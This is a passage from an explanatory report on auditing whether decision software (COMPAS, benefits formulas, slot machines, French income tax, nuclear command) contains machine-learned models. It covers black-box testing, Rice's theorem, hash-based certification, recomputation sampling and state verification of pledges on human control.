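A scan would probably miss nearly all small fitted formulas, because they produce almost none of the five signs. Suppose the benefits program ranks applications with a formula that has ten fitted coefficients. The formula needs no library, makes no network requests and has no model file. At the usual 8 bytes each, its coefficients take up 80 bytes. The median model that Xu and colleagues extracted was 1.6 megabytes, about 20,000 times as large. Sun and colleagues' tool ignores files of 8 kilobytes or less to avoid false alarms, so it would skip even a file with 1,000 such coefficients. Without that limit, it would treat every small settings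 file and price list as a possible model.

The arithmetic doesn't help identify the model either. Ten multiplications and a sum need no nested loops, and a program that calculates rent and allowances routinely does the same arithmetic. If the formula is a logistic regression, it may also call a standard routine for exponentials, which would put it on DnD's first list of candidates, but a compound interest calculation could be on that list for much the same reason.

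Office software is an even plainer case. An analyst can use a built-in spreadsheet function to fit a line to old case files, copy the coefficients into a new workbook and give that workbook to the caseworkers. The examiner can open it and read the whole formula without special tools. She will see that it multiplies months of arrears by 0.042 but, as with the €1,800 income limit, she will not see where the number came from.

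## The COMPAS risk score: what outputs can and cannot reveal

An examiner who has the benefits office's workbook can at least read its formula. When a vendor keeps the formula secret, outsiders may have to rely on a black-box test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers have tried this on COMPAS, a score that US courts, jails and probation services use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. The dispute over COMPAS was about how its formula works, not whether it contains machine learning, but it is a good guide to how much outsiders can learn from scores alone.

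Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. Staff fill in a questionnaire with up to 137 items, and the software turns the answers into raw scores. It then ranks each raw score from 1 to 10 against a comparison group of other offenders. A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge a score whose formula was secret. According to the AI Incident Database, the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2016 that judges may consider the score, though it "cannot be determinative". A New Mexico jail also uses COMPAS, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reviews four years of its predictions there.

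### Working back from the scores

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica also published its data, which came from Broward County, Florida. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) used these data to work out part of the COMPAS formula. The records cover 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and the analysis uses the 11,757 pretrial records.

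They began with the vendor's own description. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the raw score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which amounts to

$$\text{score} = -w_1 A - w_2 F + w_3 V + w_4 E + w_5 N$$

Here $A$ is the person's age and $F$ is their age at first arrest. $V$ measures past violence, $E$ measures problems with work and education, and $N$ measures past failures to comply, for instance with probation. The guide does not give the weights.

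In this formula only the two ages lower the score. At any given age, the lowest possible score therefore goes to someone with no record and no work problems who has just been arrested for the first time, so that $F = A$. If the other terms are zero, that score is $-(w_1 + w_2)A$, a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues plotted everyone's raw score against age and found that the bottom edge of the points was a curve. Along that edge, the violence score fell by 0.205 a year up to the age of about 22, but by only 0.026 a year after about 48. The score for general reoffending curved less, falling by 0.056 a year for people under 33 and 0.021 for those over 50.

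The curves are based on only 92 people for the violence score and 100 for the general one. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, so they couldn't confirm that these people had the lowest possible values on every input. But at many ages, several people shared exactly the same lowest raw score, which would be unlikely unless it was the lowest possible score for their age. The data also contain more young people than old ones, and a larger group tends to include more extreme scores. This could have distorted the curve, but it hardly changed when the researchers kept at most 150 people of each age. The finding that COMPAS did not follow the guide's formula in Broward County therefore looks solid.

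### Northpointe's reply

Two Northpointe researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, responded in the same journal. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes their reply, in which they call the formula "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and say that "appropriate variable transformations" are beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues had conjectured that COMPAS transforms age before weighting it. The quoted remarks don't deny this, and Rudin and colleagues take them to mean that it may well be true. They also point out that the "informal description" is an equation.

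Northpointe reasonably argues that a training manual need not contain every technical detail. But an incomplete manual is no use for checking the software, because the company can attribute any mismatch to a detail it left out.

Some of the company's other objections were stronger. COMPAS counts arrests, but the researchers had counted charges. When they redid part of the analysis with arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer. The company also objects to the figure of 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, says that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure needs. The count depends partly on what is treated as an input. The published violence formula has five inputs, but three of them are subscales that together draw on 26 questions.

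### What the scores left open

Rudin and colleagues could not recover how COMPAS uses criminal history. After subtracting the age curve, they tried to predict the rest of the score from people's records with several machine learning methods, and none did well. Only Northpointe could say whether this was because COMPAS gives criminal history little weight, because the missing answers matter a great deal, or because the records contain errors.

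The age curve's shape doesn't show how it was derived either. Rudin and colleagues described the curve with straight segments, a convenient approximation. For the general score, the formula $2.75 - 1.36\ln(\text{age})$ stays within 0.05 of their segments from age 18 to 70, a range over which the curve falls by about 1.8. A statistician could have chosen a logarithm by hand, since it is a standard way to make an effect taper off, or a fitting procedure could have produced another curve of nearly the same shape.

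Northpointe's documents are much more informative about whether any part of COMPAS was learned from data. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the size of each weight depends on how strongly the item was related to reoffending in Northpointe's "study data", so the weights are learned parameters. Rudin and colleagues use the term "machine learning" more narrowly, writing that COMPAS is the product of years of sociological study and not a machine learning method. They also report that Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression on a few transformed variables.

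The evidence is even clearer for PRRS-II, one of the company's pretrial scores. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), which the vendor reviewed, describes a sample of 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan. It includes a company document that identifies the method as a lasso survival model, a kind of regression that shrinks the weights and can drop weak variables.

### Eight rows

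The limits of black-box tests are easiest to see in a very small system. Suppose a court's software asks three yes-or-no questions about a defendant: whether she is under 25, has missed a court date before, and has another charge pending. There are only eight combinations of answers, so a table of eight rows completely describes what the software does.

A judge might write the rule "high risk if at least two of the three answers are yes". A training algorithm might instead use old cases to build a decision tree that gives the same results. The tree first checks whether the defendant has missed a court date. If she has, a yes to either of the other two questions is enough to rate her high risk, and if she hasn't, both answers must be yes.

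| Under 25 | Missed a court date | Charge pending | Judge's rule | Trained tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Low | Low |
| No | No | Yes | Low | Low |
| No | Yes | No | Low | Low |
| No | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Yes | No | No | Low | Low |
| Yes | No | Yes | High | High |
| Yes | Yes | No | High | High |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High | High |

An auditor can try all eight combinations in a minute. She will then know everything about what the software computes, but not whether it is the judge's rule or the tree, because both give the same output for every combination. The same is true of any two programs that always produce the same outputs, however large they are.

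Rudin and colleagues give a real example of a small rule learned by an algorithm called CORELS. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They note that it is the same readable model "regardless of what algorithm came up with" it. They were defending the rule's simplicity, and their argument would hold equally well if a person had written it.

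Outputs can still be evidence of a program's origin. A program that recognises faces in photos was almost certainly trained, because nobody has managed to write good rules for that by hand. A table for 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion rows, and a judge would struggle to write an irregular pattern across all of them. Even the narrow age bands in the CORELS rule look more like the work of an algorithm than of a legislator. The shorter and tidier a rule is, the less its outputs reveal about its origin, and a search of the shipped program also tends to miss short, tidy rules.

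Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026, with technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reported that officials expected it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but that their announcement did not explain the figure. Eight days later, Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, reported that according to Recidiviz the system is rules-based and doesn't use AI to classify anyone. Both claims could be right. But if the designers chose the rules or the points because they best predicted past assaults, the system contains learned parameters, and running it on 1,000 prisoners wouldn't reveal that. It would be more useful to ask how the state arrived at the 30% figure and whether the same data helped to set the rules.

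### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) limits what can be verified about which outputs programs give for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, such as "refuses at least one applicant", then no single method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property, though it may still be possible to verify a particular program. The theorem applies only if the programming language is powerful enough, and *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that this condition is easy to meet, because general-purpose languages such as Python satisfy it.

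Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever refuses an applicant. For any program $P$, we could build a new program that runs $P$, ignores its result, and then refuses everybody. If $P$ runs forever, the new program never refuses anyone. The new program therefore refuses somebody exactly when $P$ finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

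If a program refuses somebody, an auditor can eventually find this out by running it on more and more possible applicants and giving each run more and more time. But no general method can confirm that a program never refuses anyone in every case where that is true. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem does not establish this kind of asymmetry, which comes from the related Rice–Shapiro theorem.

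*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students use Rice's theorem to look for products whose advertising, taken literally, promises the impossible. An example would be a scanner advertised as able to tell, for any software, whether a model ever affects its decisions. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, because whether a decision would change if the model's score were different is a property of what the program computes.

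But Rice's theorem does not cover whether someone trained a program or wrote it. It applies only to properties that depend on input-output behaviour and "not on the source code", as *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) puts it. The judge's rule and the trained tree behave identically, so they share every such property. They differ in their history, because only the tree came from a training procedure. As with the €1,800 income limit, the auditor has to look for that history in records.

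### Requiring a simpler form

A regulator can also reply that she only has to assess one product, not every program, and that she can refuse to approve it until the vendor submits it in a form she can analyse. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since a method that fails on some programs can still work on all the ones she accepts. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and argues that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral.

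For example, she could require a scoring program to be a table of points with a fixed list of inputs, each with a limited range. Such a program adds up the points, compares the total with a threshold and stops. She could then use simple arithmetic to find out whether a history of drug use can ever change the outcome.

Northpointe has designed a score of roughly this kind. Its California Pretrial Assessment (CAPA) has seven items, such as the number of pending charges and the number of missed court hearings, and the score is their unweighted sum. Northpointe states in the factsheet that defendants and judges can see how it works. Requiring a simple form need not reduce accuracy much in this field. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones did.

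A program's simple form makes clear what it computes, but its origin can still be unclear. CAPA looks simple enough that a committee could have written it, yet it is a modified version of PRRS-II. The developers of PRRS-II used a statistical procedure on the Kent County data to narrow 38 candidate variables down to eight. So although CAPA has no fitted weights, its choice of items is partly based on data. On Poretschkin's scale, choosing variables automatically is level 2, one step above fitting the numbers in a fixed formula. A regulator who cares about origin would have to require both a simple form and a record of who or what chose each item and each number.

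### What an auditor can still learn from outputs

Outputs are most useful for showing that software doesn't follow the rule its vendor has stated. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, but software that follows the rule in a thousand cases could still break it in the next. If the whole rule is public, an auditor can recompute every decision. The vendor should commit to an exact version of the rule before the test so that it can't later call the rule informal.

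The auditor also needs the real inputs. Rudin and colleagues found one person with 22 arrests and 40 charges who got the lowest possible violence score, and they suspect that somebody entered the data wrongly or left some out. They may be right, but according to Northpointe's guide, someone with a violent past can still get a low score. Its example is a hypothetical 51-year-old in the top tenth for past violence whose overall score is only 3, largely because of his age.

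Outputs can also reveal a change that nobody announced. The auditor keeps a fixed set of test cases, runs them every month and compares the answers. If an update changes 1% of decisions, 300 randomly chosen cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Rerunning old cases would be a good test of compliance with Bavaria's ban on self-learning police software, because a system that keeps learning will probably start to answer some of them differently. A frozen model would pass, as would a hand-written rule. A changed answer doesn't prove that the system is learning, since a programmer may have edited a threshold. With COMPAS, the auditor should compare raw scores, because each agency chooses its own comparison group, and a new group can turn a 6 into a 7 while the formula stays the same.

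An auditor can test whether a system uses an input it is supposed to ignore by changing only that input. According to the guide, the current offence does not count towards the risk of violent reoffending. With access to the software, she could take 500 real cases, replace a burglary with an assault in each, and see whether any score changes. Any change would show that the guide's statement is false, but if no score changed, the software might still use the offence in some rare combination of inputs that she didn't try.

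Old records are a poor substitute for this experiment, as the argument over race shows. ProPublica found that race helped to predict the COMPAS score after allowing for age and criminal history. But its analysis used only three broad age groups, although scores fall steeply with age among young people. Black defendants in the data were also younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so the apparent effect of race may partly have been an effect of age. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve, adding race to their best model of the general score reduced its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends on race weakly at most. Their conclusion is more convincing than ProPublica's, but they lacked the answers on work and education, which may be related to race.

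Finally, the auditor can submit the same case twice. A fixed rule should give the same answer both times, so a different answer means that the system uses chance, changed between submissions, or depends on something the auditor can't see. In the Florida data, some people have several COMPAS scores from the same day, distinguished only by an identification number. Rudin and colleagues kept the score with the highest identification number. A clerk may have corrected a typing error, but an auditor would want to compare the questionnaires. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so inconsistent answers may be a hint that the system uses one. A scorecard or a decision tree gives the same answer every time, so consistent answers are no evidence against either.

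A product may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The Florida scores don't have this problem, because COMPAS produced them for real defendants years before anybody used them to study its formula.

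## Slot machines and French income tax: confirming the whole calculation

Outsiders who had only COMPAS's scores couldn't recover its formula. An auditor who can examine the whole calculation is much better off, because she can identify every part that runs and confirm that none is a model, instead of having to search for one. Nevada's gaming regulators do most of this for slot machines, although they are looking for cheating, not machine learning. In France, researchers rebuilt the income tax program from its published rules and compared the results with the tax authority's.

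### How Nevada approves a slot machine

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires that the outcome of a game depend only on chance, the player's skill or both, and that the machine in theory pay back at least 75% of the money wagered. The machine also must not change how it works in response to its actual hold, the share of bets it has kept. A machine that lowered its payouts after players won more than expected would be illegal, whether it used a neural network or a single "if" statement. But the regulation doesn't ban learned parameters, so a designer could let an algorithm choose the table of prizes as long as the manufacturer can demonstrate the payback percentage mathematically.

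Approval covers every "control program", meaning any software that affects whether a bet wins or loses. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) and the regulation describe these steps for a new machine:

1. An independent laboratory reviews the source code, tests the machine and certifies it.
2. The manufacturer sends the Board a full description of the machine and of each control program, signed under penalty of perjury, with the mathematics of every prize table.
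3. The Board may demand up to two working machines and take them apart. It writes its own explanation of how the machine operates, and the manufacturer has 15 business days to correct the explanation or certify it, again under penalty of perjury.
4. A casino may have to try out the machine for up to 180 days.
5. The Board's chair, or in some cases the Commission, approves or rejects the machine.

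A random number generator gets extra analysis, which Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements* (2016) divides into three parts: reading the source code, running statistical tests on the numbers, and verifying the software. The statistical tests alone would be a black-box test, which could miss a generator whose numbers look random but can be predicted by its designer.

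The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, according to a report on the website of BMM, a testing company, while state employees audit the laboratories. Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines* reports that since July 2024 the Board has relied on laboratories' results "to the fullest extent possible". A laboratory that depends on manufacturers for its income has some reason to be lenient. But it also signs under penalty of perjury, may not have a financial interest in any manufacturer, and must let the Board in at any time.

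### From the source code to the casino floor

Nevada also requires the laboratory to attest that the source code it reviewed produced "materially identical software" to the version it tested. Bavaria's Palantir software may never have undergone this check.

The word "materially" is there because compiling the same code twice often gives two slightly different files. The compiler may record the time, the name of the folder, or the order in which it read the source files. Someone then has to decide whether each difference is harmless. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes the compiler version and settings and removes timestamps and similar details, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file, bit for bit. A regulator who requires reproducible builds can have a second laboratory repeat the compilation without anyone having to judge which differences matter.

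The laboratory and the Board compare files using hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that a component list can give for each file. Nevada's usual hash function, SHA-1, turns a file of any size into 160 bits. Changing one digit in a prize table changes about half of the bits, and the chance that two unrelated files have the same hash is about 1 in $10^{48}$. The laboratory's report lists the hash of every relevant file as it will appear on the installed machine. An inspector in a casino can therefore check a machine by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the list, without understanding the machine's program.

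Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), the machine must also compare its programs and data with the approved ones every time it starts, and it may not run any program that fails this check. It must also search its rewritable storage for programs or data that shouldn't be there, and stop if it finds any. For games that run from a server, the server must check its control programs at least once every 24 hours, and nobody can get administrator access alone.

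The search for unexpected files is what makes it possible to confirm absence. Let $R$ be the set of files on the machine, $A$ the set of files that the laboratory examined, and $M$ the set of all files that contain learned parameters. Then

$$R \subseteq A \ \text{ and } \ A \cap M = \varnothing \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \cap M = \varnothing$$

A slot machine contains no model if everything on it is on the approved list and nothing on that list is a model. A vendor's component list usually doesn't prove the first condition, but Nevada checks it in the laboratory, at every start and on the casino floor. To check the second, someone has to read the approved files and find out where their numbers came from. Nevada doesn't ask its laboratories to look for learned parameters, but they already have the source code, the files and the mathematics, so adding this check would be a fairly small change.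 The standards also forbid ordinary slot machines from connecting directly to the internet, which makes it hard to use a model on somebody else's server.

### Where the chain can break

In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. There is still no practical way to make a rigged program that matches the hash of an existing one. But a dishonest manufacturer could write a harmless program and a rigged one with the same hash, and send the harmless one to the laboratory. Nevada's machines must also support a variant, HMAC SHA-1, which mixes a key into the calculation. If the inspector picks a new key on each visit, a pair prepared in advance will almost certainly give different results.

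It also matters which computer calculates the hash. A machine with rigged software could display the hash the inspector expects. She can avoid this by removing the storage and calculating the hash on her own computer.

Online gambling has a looser process. If a change has no regulatory impact, such as a database optimisation, the manufacturer can make it as soon as it has notified the Board, and then has 180 days to send a full submission with the laboratory's certificate. The Board reviews a second category of changes without a certificate. This category includes changes to player tracking, promotions and loyalty schemes, which are probably the parts of an online casino most likely to contain a model.

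Checking hashes can't reveal a problem that is already in the approved version. In the United States, an insider once added code to lottery software that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year, and the software passed certification. Testing was unlikely to reveal this. If such code acts on three days a year, a laboratory that tests the software on ten random days has a 92% chance of missing all three. The fraud was discovered after people tried to claim a large jackpot without saying who had bought the ticket. Investigators published footage of the buyer from a shop's security camera, and colleagues recognised him.

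### The French ruling on algorithms that revise their own rules

For tax and benefits, the equivalent of an approved program is a published set of rules, and French law goes a long way towards requiring one. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, ruled on a law that allowed public agencies to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The challengers argued that some algorithms teach themselves, so an agency might not know the rules behind its own decision. The court upheld the law because it allows an agency to apply only rules and criteria that the agency has defined in advance. It also set out conditions:

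- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal, and the agency must then decide without relying only on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions.

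The court added that an agency must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. It concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on algorithms that can "réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent" (revise for themselves the rules they apply) without the agency's control and validation.

That is narrower than a ban on machine learning. Like Bavaria's ban on self-learning police systems, it might allow a model that no longer learns, and it might also allow one that retrains itself every year if an official approves each new version. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. An agency could explain a scorecard to an applicant in detail but would struggle to do the same for a neural network with a million weights. These limits apply differently when a person makes the final decision with the algorithm's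 help.

Under French administrative law, an agency must tell a person who asks how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations it carried out. One of the exceptions lets universities withhold details of how they sort applicants. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses a students' union's challenge to this exception. The court left it in place, but ruled that each university must publish its criteria afterwards and state how far it used algorithms.

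### Rebuilding the tax program

French income tax is a good test of whether published rules are enough to reproduce an official result. The tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates the tax with a program written in M, a language it designed in 1990. It published most of the rules after a series of freedom-of-information requests. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, describe the 2018 version as 92,000 lines of M in 48 files.

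M is suited to auditing because it has no open-ended loops and no functions that call themselves. Every M program therefore finishes, and Rice's theorem, which applies only to more powerful languages, doesn't prevent an auditor from analysing it. A typical rule is short. In a simplified example from the paper, a household with three or more children gets a tax break of 20% of the tax it owes or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, and other households get the minimum. Parliament sets numbers like these in the tax code, where an auditor can look them up, so their origin is much easier to establish than that of a threshold in a vendor's program.

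But the published rules weren't enough to reproduce anyone's tax. In 1995 the DGFiP had added a second program, written in C, which runs the M rules several times with different inputs, for example when a calculation involves more than one year. By 2020 it had grown to 35,000 lines. The DGFiP kept it secret because it feared somebody could exploit a security flaw in it, so an outsider could not have ruled out that it contained a machine-learning model.

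It took Merigoux and colleagues more than a year to work out how M behaves. At first they typed invented households into the DGFiP's online simulator and compared the answers with their own. Later the DGFiP let them read its code in its offices, as long as they took nothing away. There they found details that their black-box tests had missed. For example, the program rounds a positive number by adding 0.50005, not 0.5, and dropping the decimals, so 10.49996 becomes 11. A recomputation with ordinary rounding would occasionally be off by a euro, and an auditor might mistake that difference for a sign of a hidden model.

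The result of their work is Mlang, an open-source program that translates the M rules into modern languages. They also designed a small language to replace the secret C code. Their version confirmed that the calculation doesn't depend on hidden information left over from one run of the rules to the next. They then compared its results with the DGFiP's:

| Test cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
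| Usable official tests, which lawyers write by hand | 476 | All matched |
| Random variations on the official tests | 1,267 | All matched |
| Cases generated to reach unexplored parts of the program | About 30,000, cut down to 275 | Exposed a few bugs in Mlang; no match rate given |
| Official tests of tax adjustments after an audit | Unknown | Not shared with the researchers |

The complete agreement on the first two groups is strong evidence that the rebuilt program is essentially the DGFiP's calculation, especially as the researchers had also read the original code. If a model had been adjusting the tax in those cases, the published rules wouldn't have produced the same amounts. The 1,267 variations add less evidence than you might expect from so many tests, because they stayed close to the official tests and left more of the program's steps unused.

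The DGFiP had agreed by 2020 to start replacing its old system with Mlang. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) says the eventual aim is to prove that the program implements tax law correctly. A proof would be better than any number of test cases because it would cover every possible tax return. An auditor would still have to check that the DGFiP's servers run the program that was proved correct, which she could do with a reproducible build and hashes.

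### What 3,000 matching decisions show

The lawyers chose the official tests rather than sampling taxpayers at random, so we can't infer from 476 matches out of 476 how often real tax bills follow the rules. An auditor has to recompute real decisions to estimate that.

Suppose the city benefits office has made a million decisions on housing allowances and says that its software only applies the published rules. An auditor picks $n$ of them at random, runs each through her own copy of the rules, and finds that every result matches. If the true share of decisions that don't match is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. She can be 95% confident that $p$ is below the value that makes this chance 5%:

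$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 decisions the limit is about 0.1%, so up to about 1,000 in a million decisions could still not follow the rules.

| Decisions recomputed, all matching | Upper limit on the mismatch rate | Mismatches still possible in a million | Chance of catching at least one if there are 100 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
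| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 | 95% |

A sample of 3,000 gives almost the same limit on the mismatch rate for a million decisions as for 40 million, though for 40 million that limit would allow 40,000 mismatches. Since a computer can do the recomputation, the auditor may as well check all million decisions if she can get the data, which eliminates sampling error.

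If she has to sample, she should think about where a model would be used. Suppose 1% of the applicants are self-employed, and the office uses a hidden model only for them. A random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 self-employed applicants. Even if all 30 match, up to 9.5% of the decisions about self-employed people, or 950 of the 10,000, could still be wrong. She would do better to draw a separate sample of 3,000 from that group.

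A mismatch doesn't prove that the software contains a model. It may come from a typing error, an outdated rule or strange rounding, as in the French program. But the auditor has to explain each mismatch, and she can't simply discard those she has explained. If one of the 3,000 decisions doesn't match, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

### When the statistics apply

The auditor has to pick the sample herself, after the office has made the decisions. If the office picks the sample, it can leave out the cases in which it used a model. If the office knows in advance which cases she will check, it can switch the model off for those.

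She also needs every input as it stood on the day of the decision. If the file doesn't record the applicant's rent, she can't recompute the allowance, and if the office corrected the rent afterwards, she may get a mismatch even if the software followed the rules. Ideally, she should get some inputs from another source, such as the landlord or the tax database. Otherwise an office that wanted to hide a model could change the recorded inputs until the rules gave the model's answer.

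Finally, the rules must leave no discretion. Suppose they set the allowance at "between €100 and €150 a month, according to need". A caseworker or a model could then choose any amount in that range. The auditor would find that every decision complies with the rules, but she wouldn't learn who or what chose €110 rather than €140. French income tax is unusually suitable for recomputation because nearly everyone with the same return owes the same amount, while decisions on child protection or parole are much less suitable.

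Even when all of this holds, matching results show only that a model made no difference to the sampled decisions. To confirm that no model is present, the auditor needs evidence about the files themselves, like the evidence Nevada collects.

### Learned inputs and the choice of whom to audit

Recomputation starts from the inputs, so it can't detect a model that produced one of them. If the benefits office holds every application with a fraud score above 700 from an outside firm, all 3,000 sampled cases will match that rule, even if the scores came from a model. The auditor therefore has to trace each input to its source. A date of birth from a register is fine. For a fraud score, she would have to examine the firm's calculation in the same way, and the firm may refuse to show it.

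A model can also select which cases an official looks into. The French tax authority uses data mining to help decide whom to audit. Suppose two self-employed decorators each leave €5,000 of income off their returns, and a model picks out only one of them. An inspector checks her books and adds the €5,000. At a tax rate of 30%, she owes another €1,500, plus any penalty. If we recompute both tax bills from the final figures in the files, both match the law, even though one decorator paid €1,500 more because the model picked her out.

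Nevada's slot machines have a similar gap. A machine may use an "identifier", a fact about the player such as how often she visits the casino, to decide which games to offer her. Every game must be fair, meaning that chance or skill decides the outcome, but one might pay back 95% of bets in the long run and another 85%. A player who bets $1,000 would lose $50 on average on the first and $150 on the second. The Nevada Gaming Commission defines an identifier as a "specific and verifiable fact" based on objective criteria. A count of visits clearly qualifies, but a model's prediction that the player is about to leave arguably doesn't.

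The remedy in both cases is to recompute the selection as well as the result. Nevada makes this partly possible by requiring the system to record each identifier it assigns and the reason, and to keep the record for at least 30 days. An inspector could take a week of these records and check whether the stated facts and rules lead to the games players were offered. A tax authority that claimed to choose its audits by fixed rules would have to disclose those rules, at least to the auditor, and let her apply them to every taxpayer. She would need the files of people the authority didn't audit as well as those it did, because failing to audit someone the rules select is also a mismatch. If the authority claimed to choose at random, it could commit in advance to the method and to a public source of random numbers, such as a later lottery draw, so that she could select the same names herself.

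## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions: verification between states

An auditor can recompute French tax bills because the rules are public and there are millions of bills to check. She could not do this for nuclear launch decisions, because the procedures and software are secret. There are also no recent decisions to recompute, since no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Several governments have promised that humans, not AI, will control the decision to launch, but none has agreed to let another country check.

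### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the statement.

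France and the UK have made a broader promise of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) cites both promises. In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that nuclear states use to command their weapons. It also urged those states to publish policies saying that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The states could choose whether to tell other countries how they put this into practice.

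The resolution received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions at the United Nations. The United States, France and the UK voted against it, although it cites their own promises. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it. No nuclear weapon state voted for it, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

In November 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi reached a vaguer understanding in Shenzhen, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on television the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope first as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions". A single drone strike might fall under the first wording but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes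 in its headline that neither side has explained how this will work.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration at Shenzhen. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gives no time frame, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not list AI among the agreed subjects. At a UN conference two weeks later, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

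These promises cover different things. This table applies their wording to three possible designs:

| Promise | Software launches by itself | A model recommends a launch and a president approves it | A model decides which sensor readings count as an attack, and people do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| France and the UK | Forbidden | Allowed if people are also involved in preparing the advice | Allowed only with human involvement at that step |
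| Resolution 80/23 | Forbidden | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed with human oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

All four are use restrictions, and none requires a nuclear command system to be free of machine learning. A country could also break them without using machine learning. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if its leaders were dead. By most accounts, sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions and a few officers in a bunker made the final decision. Without the officers, Perimeter would have launched missiles by itself using hand-written rules.

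### Why other countries can't check

Most nuclear-armed countries probably keep the narrow promise that no machine launches nuclear weapons by itself, since leaders rarely want to give up that power. But this argument relies on leaders' motives, and one who feared a surprise attack might decide to let a machine launch.

Inspecting the software would give better evidence, but it would also help an attacker. If Chinese inspectors read the American early-warning code and learned that it ignores objects below a certain brightness, they would know how to hide a missile. The US would want to change the code as soon as they left, and their findings would then no longer apply to the software in use. A country worried about losing its weapons in a first strike has even more reason to refuse, since the code could reveal how orders reach its submarines and missile crews.

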